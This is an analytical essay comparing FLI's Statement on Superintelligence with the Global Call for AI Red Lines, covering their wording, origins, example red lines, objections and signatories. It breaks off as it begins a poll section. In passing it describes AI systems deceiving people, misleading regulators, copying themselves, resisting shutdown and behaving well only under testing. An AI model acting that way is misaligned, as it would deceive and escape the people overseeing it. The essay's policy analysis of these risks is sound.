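# The Statement on Superintelligence and the Global Call for AI Red Lines compared

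## The two appeals of autumn 2025: texts, organisers and origins

The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* are public appeals for limits on artificial intelligence. Both are short open letters with long lists of signatories. Three organisations launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on 22 October. The Global Call asks governments to agree on things that AI systems must never do and that people must never do with them, but leaves the list to later negotiation. The Statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence, a kind of AI that nobody has yet built. Whether the two requests compete, overlap or complete each other depends largely on their wording.

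### The texts

The Statement is a single sentence under a short preamble. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This is a conditional prohibition, a ban that stays in force until stated conditions are met. The sentence contains no date, no authority to impose the ban, and no test for when consensus or buy-in has been reached.

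In the preamble, FLI defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than every human at "essentially all cognitive tasks", and says that many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade. A program that beats every living chess player would not qualify, nor would one that only matches a good professional at every task. FLI grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then lists concerns about going further, from humans losing their economic role, freedom, dignity and control to threats to national security and even human extinction. Its stated purpose for the text is fairly modest, to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. An official who privately doubts the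 race may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public list of names reduces that fear.

FLI has not always used the preamble's definition, which sets the threshold at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Chase Hardin of FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A ban based on that definition would cover more systems. The preamble is the better guide because it appears above the sentence that people signed.

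The Global Call is longer, with three paragraphs followed by a request. In the first paragraph the signatories praise AI's potential and warn that AI could soon "far surpass human capabilities" and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. In the second they write that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully while gaining more autonomy, and that many experts expect "meaningful human control" to become harder to keep. In the third they ask governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary promises, so that every provider of advanced AI is accountable to the same thresholds. The Global Call then requests an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines "operational" and backed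 by "robust enforcement mechanisms".

A red line is a specific AI use or behaviour that states agree to prohibit in all circumstances. A use red line bans something people do with AI, such as giving it authority over a nuclear launch, while a behaviour red line bans AI systems that can do a certain thing, such as copy themselves without authorisation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a launch-day post on the OECD's AI policy site, shows how mass surveillance can call for both. A use red line forbids people to employ a system for mass surveillance, even though the system may be technically able to watch public spaces. A behaviour red line requires developers to build the system so that it will not conduct such surveillance even when a user instructs it to, and to demonstrate this before release. The campaign offers examples of both kinds but endorses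 none, and it wants scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions together.

FLI mentions extinction in its preamble, but the Global Call does not. In a comment under the launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one of the organisers explained that the team had hesitated over the word and dropped it because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing human control instead, which they regard as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had also told them that policymakers find loss of control more concrete. The team's judgement about who would have signed is hard to check. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed both appeals, but one signature is weak evidence against a claim about most heads of state.

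### Dates and variants

FLI launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. It gives this date in its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the news site Semafor reported the launch that same day in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Two other FLI publications give different dates. The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, although its text announces a launch "today", and FLI's list of its open letters dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, which is the date of the Global Call.

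The Global Call's date is certain, but one word of its text is in doubt. In the OECD post, the signatories urge an "international political agreement". A political agreement is usually a declaration without legal force, while an "international agreement" could equally be a treaty. The word "political" does not appear in the campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), or in the passage of the letter that the news site CoinGeek quoted on 25 September. It was also absent from the text on the campaign's site in February and July 2026. If the letter ever included the word, the organisers removed it within three days of the launch.

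The organisers seem to want something binding, since they warn in the launch release of what may happen without "binding international rules". But their timetable is looser than the letter's. The letter calls for a finished agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. In the questions and answers on the campaign's site, the organisers propose only that by then either the General Assembly pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states issue a ministerial statement to open talks on a treaty.

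### The organisers

FLI was founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. MIT professor Max Tegmark is its president, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre is its executive director.

The Global Call began with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent nonprofit in Paris that does technical research and advises governments on the major risks of AI. CeSIA brought in two partners, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). The Future Society, an independent nonprofit founded in 2014, advises policymakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere on AI governance. CHAI, a research centre founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that provably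 act on human preferences.

CHAI's part in the campaign has become less clear over time. The launch release lists CHAI, CeSIA and The Future Society as co-organisers, alongside 20 partner organisations. By July 2026 the campaign's site named only CeSIA and The Future Society as managers, but still labelled Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, an "Organizer". Both descriptions can be right, since CHAI could have helped organise the launch without managing the campaign afterwards. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from The Future Society, uses a third term, saying that the organisation "co-presented" the campaign at the General Assembly.

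Tegmark, one of FLI's leaders, signed the Global Call. Aguirre, another FLI leader, gave a keynote at AI Safety Connect, as Communications of the ACM reported. The Call's organisers had planned to present their text at that event, which was held during the UN week.

### Two letters of 2023

FLI had tried to stop AI development once before. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, it asked all AI labs to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Semafor wrote that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

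The Statement differs from that letter in almost every detail. In 2023 FLI used a product already on sale as its threshold, set a time limit and addressed the companies first, whereas the Statement concerns a hypothetical system, has no time limit and addresses nobody by name. The reasoning behind the Statement's two conditions, however, already appears in the letter. FLI wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, which is close to the first condition. It also wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions for everyone else, which looks like the origin of the second condition, public buy-in.

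FLI took the Statement's one-sentence format and a good part of its introduction from the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in the United States, published in May 2023. The earlier statement ranked reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It asked for no particular policy, which is probably one reason the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all sign. Both introductions call the text "succinct" and say its purpose is to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and public figures hold a certain view. In 2023 that view was that the most severe risks deserve to be taken seriously, and in 2025 it was opposition to a rush to superintelligence.

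The Center for AI Safety describes the same lineage in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It says its own letter aimed to establish a consensus about risk, FLI's first letter demanded a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the Statement does some of both. The Statement omits the pause letter's threshold, timetable and plan for how to use the time.

### Beijing and Seoul

The Global Call has different origins, in earlier attempts by scientists and companies to write down limits on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with five red lines. Under the statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. None should take actions that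 unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other four lines.

To enforce the red lines, the participants wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to use an international audit to exclude countries with weak rules from global markets. Developers would bear the burden of proof. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the hosts' own account, since FAR.AI ran the project that hosts the dialogues, and the officials' enthusiasm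 did not commit them to anything. A follow-up dialogue in Venice that September dealt with how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

The ban on self-improvement matters most for comparing the two appeals. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. If each round speeds up the next, capability could grow faster than anyone's ability to check it, and many researchers regard this as the most likely route to superintelligence. The Beijing participants had it in mind, since their first line also covers an AI system that creates new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The organisers of the Global Call kept a version of that line among their examples. When a LessWrong reader asked why superintelligence itself was missing from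 the list, one of them answered that the aim was to draw a line at its precursors, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement". The reader replied that AI labs already use AI in their research, so a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement might leave a person in the loop who merely rubber-stamps the machine's decisions.

The campaign's examples also include weapons and cyberattacks from the Beijing list, but not power seeking or deception. The OECD post suggests a reason for omitting power seeking, namely that it is hard to say when a system is unduly increasing its influence. It is unclear, for example, whether a persuasive answer counts, or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. Self-replication is easier to test for because it consists of identifiable actions. The campaign also added red lines on uses of AI, which the Beijing scientists had not proposed,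 and drew them partly from older documents such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance.

On 21 May 2024, two months after Beijing, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy such a model at all. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, called the thresholds red lines in the British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning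 North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), though the companies did not use that term for them.

The promises were voluntary, and compliance was patchy. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, lists only twelve companies with a published policy, ten of them from the original sixteen. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung are not listed. The organisers of the Global Call, who started work after the French summit, based their case on this weakness. They argued in the launch post that nothing prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none, and that careful companies lose ground to careless ones, so governments should set the thresholds for all.

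That is a reasonable diagnosis, but a company may cross a Seoul threshold if it can reduce the risk enough, while the red lines the campaign wants would hold in all circumstances. To "build upon and enforce" the companies' promises, as the Global Call asks, governments would have to turn conditional limits into absolute ones. In this respect the Seoul commitments are closer in form to the Statement, whose prohibition is also conditional and would end once developers show they can proceed safely and the public agrees.

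## What each appeal would forbid

FLI built the Statement around one technology that companies say they want to create. The Global Call starts from harms that governments already want to prevent, whatever kind of AI causes them. The two bans differ mostly because of this.

### The argument for the Statement

The Future of Life Institute does not number its premises, but the preamble and the launch release contain four. One, stated in the preamble, is that companies are trying to build superintelligence. This is the easiest premise to accept because the companies' aims are public. Hardin adds that leading experts expect such systems in less than ten years.

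Another reason for the ban is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. In the release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants researchers to work out first how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through malicious use or through misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The actor Stephen Fry goes further and calls superintelligence uncontrollable "by definition". That does not follow from FLI's definition, which covers how well a system performs, not whether people could control it. FLI needs only the weaker claim that nobody has a method of control today, which also explains why the ban could end, since somebody may find one.

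The other two premises concern harm and consent. The possible harms FLI lists range up to human extinction, and no regulator could learn from a disaster on that scale and tighten the rules afterward. On consent, Aguirre complains in the release that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity "if this is OK", and he cites FLI's own poll as evidence that people object.

The conditions for lifting the ban match these premises. Scientific consensus would settle the worry about control and much of the worry about harm, and public buy-in would provide the missing consent. FLI requires both, so a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would stay banned if the public did not want it.

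Several signatories also argue that superintelligence is unnecessary because controllable AI tools can cure diseases and solve practical problems without it. If tools can deliver most of the benefits, waiting does little harm. But if some cures would come decades sooner with superintelligence, people would die during the wait, and a supporter of the ban has to argue that the danger outweighs those deaths. The release contains no estimate of the harm from waiting.

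### The argument for the Global Call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines starts from the claim that some AI risks are unacceptable to every state. Its organisers report in the site's questions and answers that they held six workshops in five countries, and that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the claim, since people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour having some, and a diplomat's opinion there does not bind a government.

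In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's site, supporters of the campaign argue that these risks cross borders, so a patchwork of national rules cannot contain a pandemic or a financial crisis that begins with misuse in one country.

The organisers argue that a minimum agreement is feasible because even rival governments share an interest in avoiding such disasters, and that past arms treaties show rivals can agree. They also say that time is short. They expect control to become technically and politically harder, and they cite a forecast in which the median expert estimate is that AI will be able to copy itself and spread across the internet on its own in 2027.

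The premise about feasibility means that the argument supports only bans that rival governments would accept. It therefore doesn't support a ban on superintelligence while a major power wants to build one, however great the danger. FLI's argument doesn't have this limit, but it also gives no reason to expect that governments would agree.

### A ban that can end and bans that cannot

The Statement's signatories want to prohibit the development of one level of general capability, but they ask for no limits on what people do with weaker systems. The prohibition is conditional, so it could end next year or never. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about a similar appeal, defends the phrase "ban or pause", arguing that a pause can be indefinite and a ban temporary. FLI's prohibition could therefore be called either a ban or a pause.

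The Global Call asks states to choose permanent bans on particular uses and behaviours. Many of the campaign's examples contain a qualification, such as "without meaningful human control" or "without explicit human authorization". Unlike FLI's conditions, these qualifications are part of the description of the forbidden act, so meeting them once does not end the ban. A developer who got permission for one round of self-improvement would need it again for the next, whereas FLI's prohibition would end for everyone once its conditions were met.

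### The campaign's example red lines

The organisers list ten examples. Six are use red lines:

- handing nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deploying AI that deceives users into thinking they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or enabling hidden or manipulative interactions with minors
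- using AI that persuades better than human experts to manipulate large populations.

Some are more than prohibitions. The entry on children also calls for mandatory impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, which is ordinary regulation.

One of the four behaviour red lines covers AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction. Another covers the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The latter would include, at a minimum, AI that carries out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure by itself, and AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

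The line on self-replication and self-improvement would ban developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If "capable" is read strictly, developers could not build a system that can copy itself, because it would keep that ability even when its owner withheld permission. On a looser reading, they could build it as long as they reliably prevented it from acting without permission. The campaign took this line from the IDAIS scientists in Beijing and loosened it. It dropped their requirement of human assistance and added the word "significantly", which leaves room for small improvements that nobody has approved. It also left out their clause about AI that creates new systems as able as itself, so a model that designs its own successor might fall outside the campaign's wording.

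The termination principle would ban the development of AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them. The organisers adapted it from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 document backed by hundreds of experts. The guidelines oblige people to shut down a system they can no longer control. The campaign's version applies earlier, to the developers building the system. This red line and the one on self-replication support each other, because a system that has copied itself onto other people's computers is hard to switch off.

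Read strictly, the termination principle might also forbid publishing the weights of a powerful model (the numbers needed to run it), because nobody can recall every downloaded copy. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes model weights, signed the Global Call without contradicting itself, because signing does not commit anyone to any of the examples.

### Four test cases

Governments have not yet agreed on a list of red lines, so the Global Call itself forbids nothing in the cases below. This section compares the Statement with the campaign's examples, assuming states adopt those examples as written.

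The Statement does not cover a narrow AI system that helps a user design a pathogen, because a tool that is good only at biology does not outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Global Call's example red line on weapons of mass destruction does cover it, at least once it is deployed. A developer who kept the tool in-house might escape the campaign's wording, which mentions only deployment. The boundary would also need to be defined more precisely, since the same tool might help a laboratory design a vaccine. The corresponding behaviour red line in the OECD post forbids giving an "unauthorised user" detailed, actionable help with bioweapons, which implies that some users would be authorised.

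The Statement also does not apply to a chatbot that poses as a person, because such a chatbot can fool its users even if it is much less capable than they are. The campaign's example covers a chatbot that does not disclose that it is an AI. The OECD post describes a stricter limit on behaviour, under which the system must never claim to be a real person or physically present, even when a user orders it to.

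Suppose a company sets out to build superintelligence, with a working off switch and a person who signs off each step. The Statement forbids the project. The safeguards might help persuade scientists, but the company could not lift the ban on its own judgement, and it would still need public support. The example red lines would probably allow the project, because a working switch satisfies the termination principle and the signatures count as explicit authorisation, provided the system really cannot act without them. The organisers could reply that no switch would work on a system that can outwit its operators. If they are right, the termination principle effectively bans superintelligence, but somebody would first have to decide whether a given switch works, and the campaign's wording leaves that open.

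The hardest case is AI that speeds up AI research with its developer's approval. This is already happening at Anthropic, which invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators spent 11 weeks on the review and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's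 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Whether the Statement covers this work depends on what "development" means. If it means work done for the purpose of building superintelligence, the Statement could cover much of the research at any company with that aim. If it means producing the result, the Statement covers only the system that would cross the threshold. The second reading seems more natural, given that FLI praises AI tools in the preamble, and it would not cover the acceleration at Anthropic. The example red line on self-improvement does not cover it either, because Anthropic has authorised the work. The Beijing wording would apply only if the models could do the work without human help. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that experts at a London meeting in December 2025 discussed a ban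 on AI systems that update their own weights while running, but such a ban is a poor fit for models that help people build the next model.

Approval may also come to mean less as the work speeds up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Research needs both experiments and labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, each researcher does ten days' work in a day, and it is hard to see how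 whoever approves the results could check them all.

By September 2026 the organisers of both appeals were asking for limits on this kind of research. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". FLI also signed the statement, which makes no exception for work that a developer has approved.

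Neither appeal forbids everything the other does. A government could enforce the Statement in full and still allow the pathogen tool and the deceptive chatbot. It could also adopt all ten example red lines without banning a carefully supervised superintelligence project. The red lines would still be needed if scientists and the public one day agreed to superintelligence, because its developers would have to keep it from designing weapons or posing as a human.

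### Objections to the Statement

Critics have said that the Statement's central term, "superintelligence", is too loose for a ban. The preamble and the press release set different thresholds, and a developer could always point to some task at which its model still fails. Bengio adds to the confusion in the release by speaking of systems that may surpass "most individuals" within a few years, a lower bar than surpassing all humans. Tegmark has replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public appeal, but it helps less with the law that would have to follow, because inspectors could see children working, whereas this ban must take effect before superintelligence exists. Regulators would need something they can measure earlier, such as computing power or the degree of self-improvement.

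Some sympathisers think the threshold is too high rather than too vague. They argue that if a system matched people at every task, its owner might be able to make it superintelligent just by adding hardware to run it faster or in many copies. A ban that begins at superintelligence could then come too late.

The Statement also names nobody to judge whether there is scientific consensus or public buy-in. FLI's *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) later called on every country to introduce licensing, under which companies would have to guarantee that systems are safe and controllable before development and again before release. A licensing authority could judge safety, but its decision would not amount to scientific consensus, and it remains unclear who would measure public buy-in.

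The most developed criticism comes from Dean Ball, a former White House staffer now at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the proposal counterproductive and silly. Ball told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball objects that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without first building it. A ban that ends on proof of safety would therefore need a "sanctioned venue and institution" to build it, and Ball fears that such a global body would hold almost unchecked power. Ball worries most about this condition for lifting the ban, which FLI probably meant as a concession, and has said that he would not have objected to a call never to build superintelligence.

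In reply, the writer Scott Alexander asked why even the institution Ball fears would be worse than doing nothing, which in practice means letting companies build superintelligence as soon as they can. Proof also may not require the finished system. Nuclear regulators demand evidence of very low failure rates before a plant begins to operate, and engineers provide it from designs, components and smaller tests. For AI, the evidence would have to come from weaker systems, and a superintelligence might behave in ways that they did not. Ball's objection is strongest here, and the first of FLI's conditions may be impossible to meet without a breakthrough in the science of control.

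Stuart Russell, whose research centre helped to launch the Global Call, denies that the Statement is a ban "in the usual sense". In the Statement's launch release, he calls it "a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction. Regulators already require safety measures for medicines and aircraft, and these requirements are not considered bans. But the Statement also requires public buy-in, which regulators do not ask for before they license an aircraft. And a requirement that nobody can yet meet works as a ban until someone can.

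### Objections to the Global Call

The Global Call is open to the opposite complaint, that it asks for limits without naming any. Two people could sign it while disagreeing about every item on the list, and no company could break it. It leaves the definitions to negotiators, who can build on limits that governments and companies have already accepted. This is a sensible way to start negotiations, but it means the signatures are evidence of support for having red lines and little evidence of support for any particular one.

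A related risk is that negotiators will settle on very little. The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and mean this as a point in their favour. At the London meeting, some participants worried that non-democratic states would block or dilute the standards in UN talks, and The Future Society notes that national exemptions and loopholes could weaken them further. The easiest lines to agree on may be those that governments have already accepted, such as human control of nuclear weapons. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2026) proposes something more demanding. It wants enforceable red lines to be the "minimum common denominator for accountability", a floor on which states could build stricter rules. This would work well for chatbots that pose as people, which any country can ban at home, but badly for loss of control, where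 one permissive country might be enough to cause a disaster everywhere.

Verification is probably the hardest problem. In the OECD post, the campaign's supporters ask whether developers of current language models can prove that their systems will never cross a given line, and answer "probably they cannot". The models' inner workings are opaque, and because the models learn by imitating people, they may pick up unsafe behaviour. A low average error rate in tests is not enough, because users deliberately search for the rare prompt that defeats the safeguards. The Future Society adds that a system may behave well during a test and pursue other goals afterwards.

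According to the post, developers must carry the burden of proof, and those who cannot meet it should redesign their systems. If governments took this literally, behaviour red lines would be much more disruptive in the short run than the Statement. No developer can prove that its chatbot will refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, so today's chatbots would have to come off the market, while the Statement would leave them on sale. Governments would more likely accept good test results in place of proof. The red lines would then be less disruptive, but some systems that cross them would pass the tests.

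## Who signed, and how the press read the names

Neither appeal has legal force, so most of its influence depends on who signed it. The two campaigns recruited very different people because FLI wanted to show officials that opposition to superintelligence is widespread, while the Global Call's organisers wanted a coalition that diplomats would take seriously.

### Two ways of collecting names

The Global Call for AI Red Lines invites people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign through a form, and its organisers review each submission before publishing the name. Anyone can sign the Statement on Superintelligence, though FLI lists its prominent signatories first.

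More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines when it launched in September 2025. By July 2026, more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations had signed it.

The Statement gained signatures so quickly on its first day that news reports give different totals. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports more than 700 signatories, while Fortune (2025) reports more than 1,000. That evening the Future of Life Institute posted that the count had passed 15,000, and by the end of October it reported almost 65,000. In July 2026 the Statement's page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign group.

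The July total conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) online index of open letters, which in June 2026 showed 134,015 signatures for the Statement, nearly twice as many. The lower number seems more reliable, since it comes from the page where people sign and FLI says how many of the signatures came from Ekō. If it is right, about nine in ten signatories had joined by the end of October.

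The Statement's total is hundreds of times larger on either figure, mostly because its form was open to the public. A diplomat would probably care more about one former president's signature than about another ten thousand signatures, while a member of Congress might well care more about the ten thousand.

### Laureates, leaders and celebrities

The Global Call's organisers counted ten Nobel laureates among its signatories at launch, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted five for the Statement on Superintelligence. FLI's count includes someone who received the Peace Prize on behalf of an organisation, and the Global Call's count probably does too.

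Nine people on the Global Call's list hold Nobel prizes of their own: Daron Acemoglu, Jennifer Doudna, Oliver Hart, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Giorgio Parisi, Maria Ressa, Juan Manuel Santos and Joseph Stiglitz. If all nine had signed by the launch, the tenth laureate counted then was presumably Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) when it won the 2013 Peace Prize. The site labels Üzümcü a recipient "on Behalf of the OPCW". Two more signatories, Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini, have Nobel labels because they held posts at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which shared the Peace Prize in 2007. By July 2026 the organisers were advertising 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The names on the site add up to 15 only if Üzümcü, Jouzel and Valentini are all counted.

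In the launch release, Hardin names FLI's five Nobel laureates: Hinton, Acemoglu, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, and Beatrice Fihn. Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Peace Prize, and the release calls her a laureate without noting that the prize went to the organization. If only personal prizes count, the Global Call still leads, with nine laureates to the Statement's four at its launch. FLI's newsletter reported eight laureates by the end of October but did not name them.

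The Global Call also has many more former leaders. Its organisers counted nine former heads of state and ministers at launch and eleven by July 2026. They include former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Peru, a former prime minister of Italy, and several former ministers from Europe and Latin America. Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, also signed. FLI names only one former head of state in its release, Mary Robinson of Ireland.

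FLI had more success with American political figures, on both the left and the right. The Statement's signatories include Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. By the end of October the list included seven former members of Congress from both parties. Religious figures also signed, including Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. So did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and the musicians will.i.am, Grimes and Kate Bush. The Global Call's organisers highlighted nobody comparable from the American right, and their best-known cultural figures, Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, also signed the Statement.

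Chinese support is stronger for the Global Call. Four prominent Chinese academics signed it: Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Yao and Zhang also signed the Statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute, Zeng's institute and the company Z.ai signed the Global Call too. The institutes' signatures matter because a Chinese official can't dismiss them as private opinion as easily as a single professor's.

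### Who signed both

At least ten people signed both appeals. Five are AI scientists: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yao and Zhang. The others are the economist Acemoglu, Robinson, Harari, Fry, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. The true overlap is probably larger, because tens of thousands of people signed the Statement.

The evidence on which organisers signed both documents is incomplete. Tegmark signed the Global Call, but FLI's release quotes him as FLI's president, not as a signatory of the Statement. Russell, who founded CHAI, signed both. The Global Call's lead organisers are Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, and CHAI's Mark Nitzberg also helped organise it. FLI names none of these three in its release or newsletter, so it is unclear whether they signed the Statement.

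Segerie has at least considered the same idea. In a reply to critics on LessWrong, Segerie listed some "more aggressive" red lines that negotiators could adopt, including a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". That is FLI's first condition almost word for word, though Segerie credited it to a letter from the Vatican.

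### Company employees

Four senior people at leading AI companies signed the Global Call: Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The launch release names the other three but not Pachocki, so he may have signed later. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also mentions signatories from Microsoft. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

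The Statement attracted fewer company employees at first. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) counted two, from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of October, FLI also reported signatures from researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, without naming them. Its release and newsletter mention none of the four company employees who signed the Global Call. In CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because each feels an "irresistible pressure" to keep going and not be overtaken.

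The contrast is not surprising. An OpenAI employee can endorse red lines in general without criticising any current project, but signing the Statement means opposing OpenAI's stated goal of building superintelligence.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a milder request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki signed again, this time alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) contains 1,134 signatures, of which 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Reluctance to be named on even this milder request probably helps explain why few employees publicly backed a ban.

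### FLI's poll and the 95% claim

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) gives the full results of the poll that FLI released with the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

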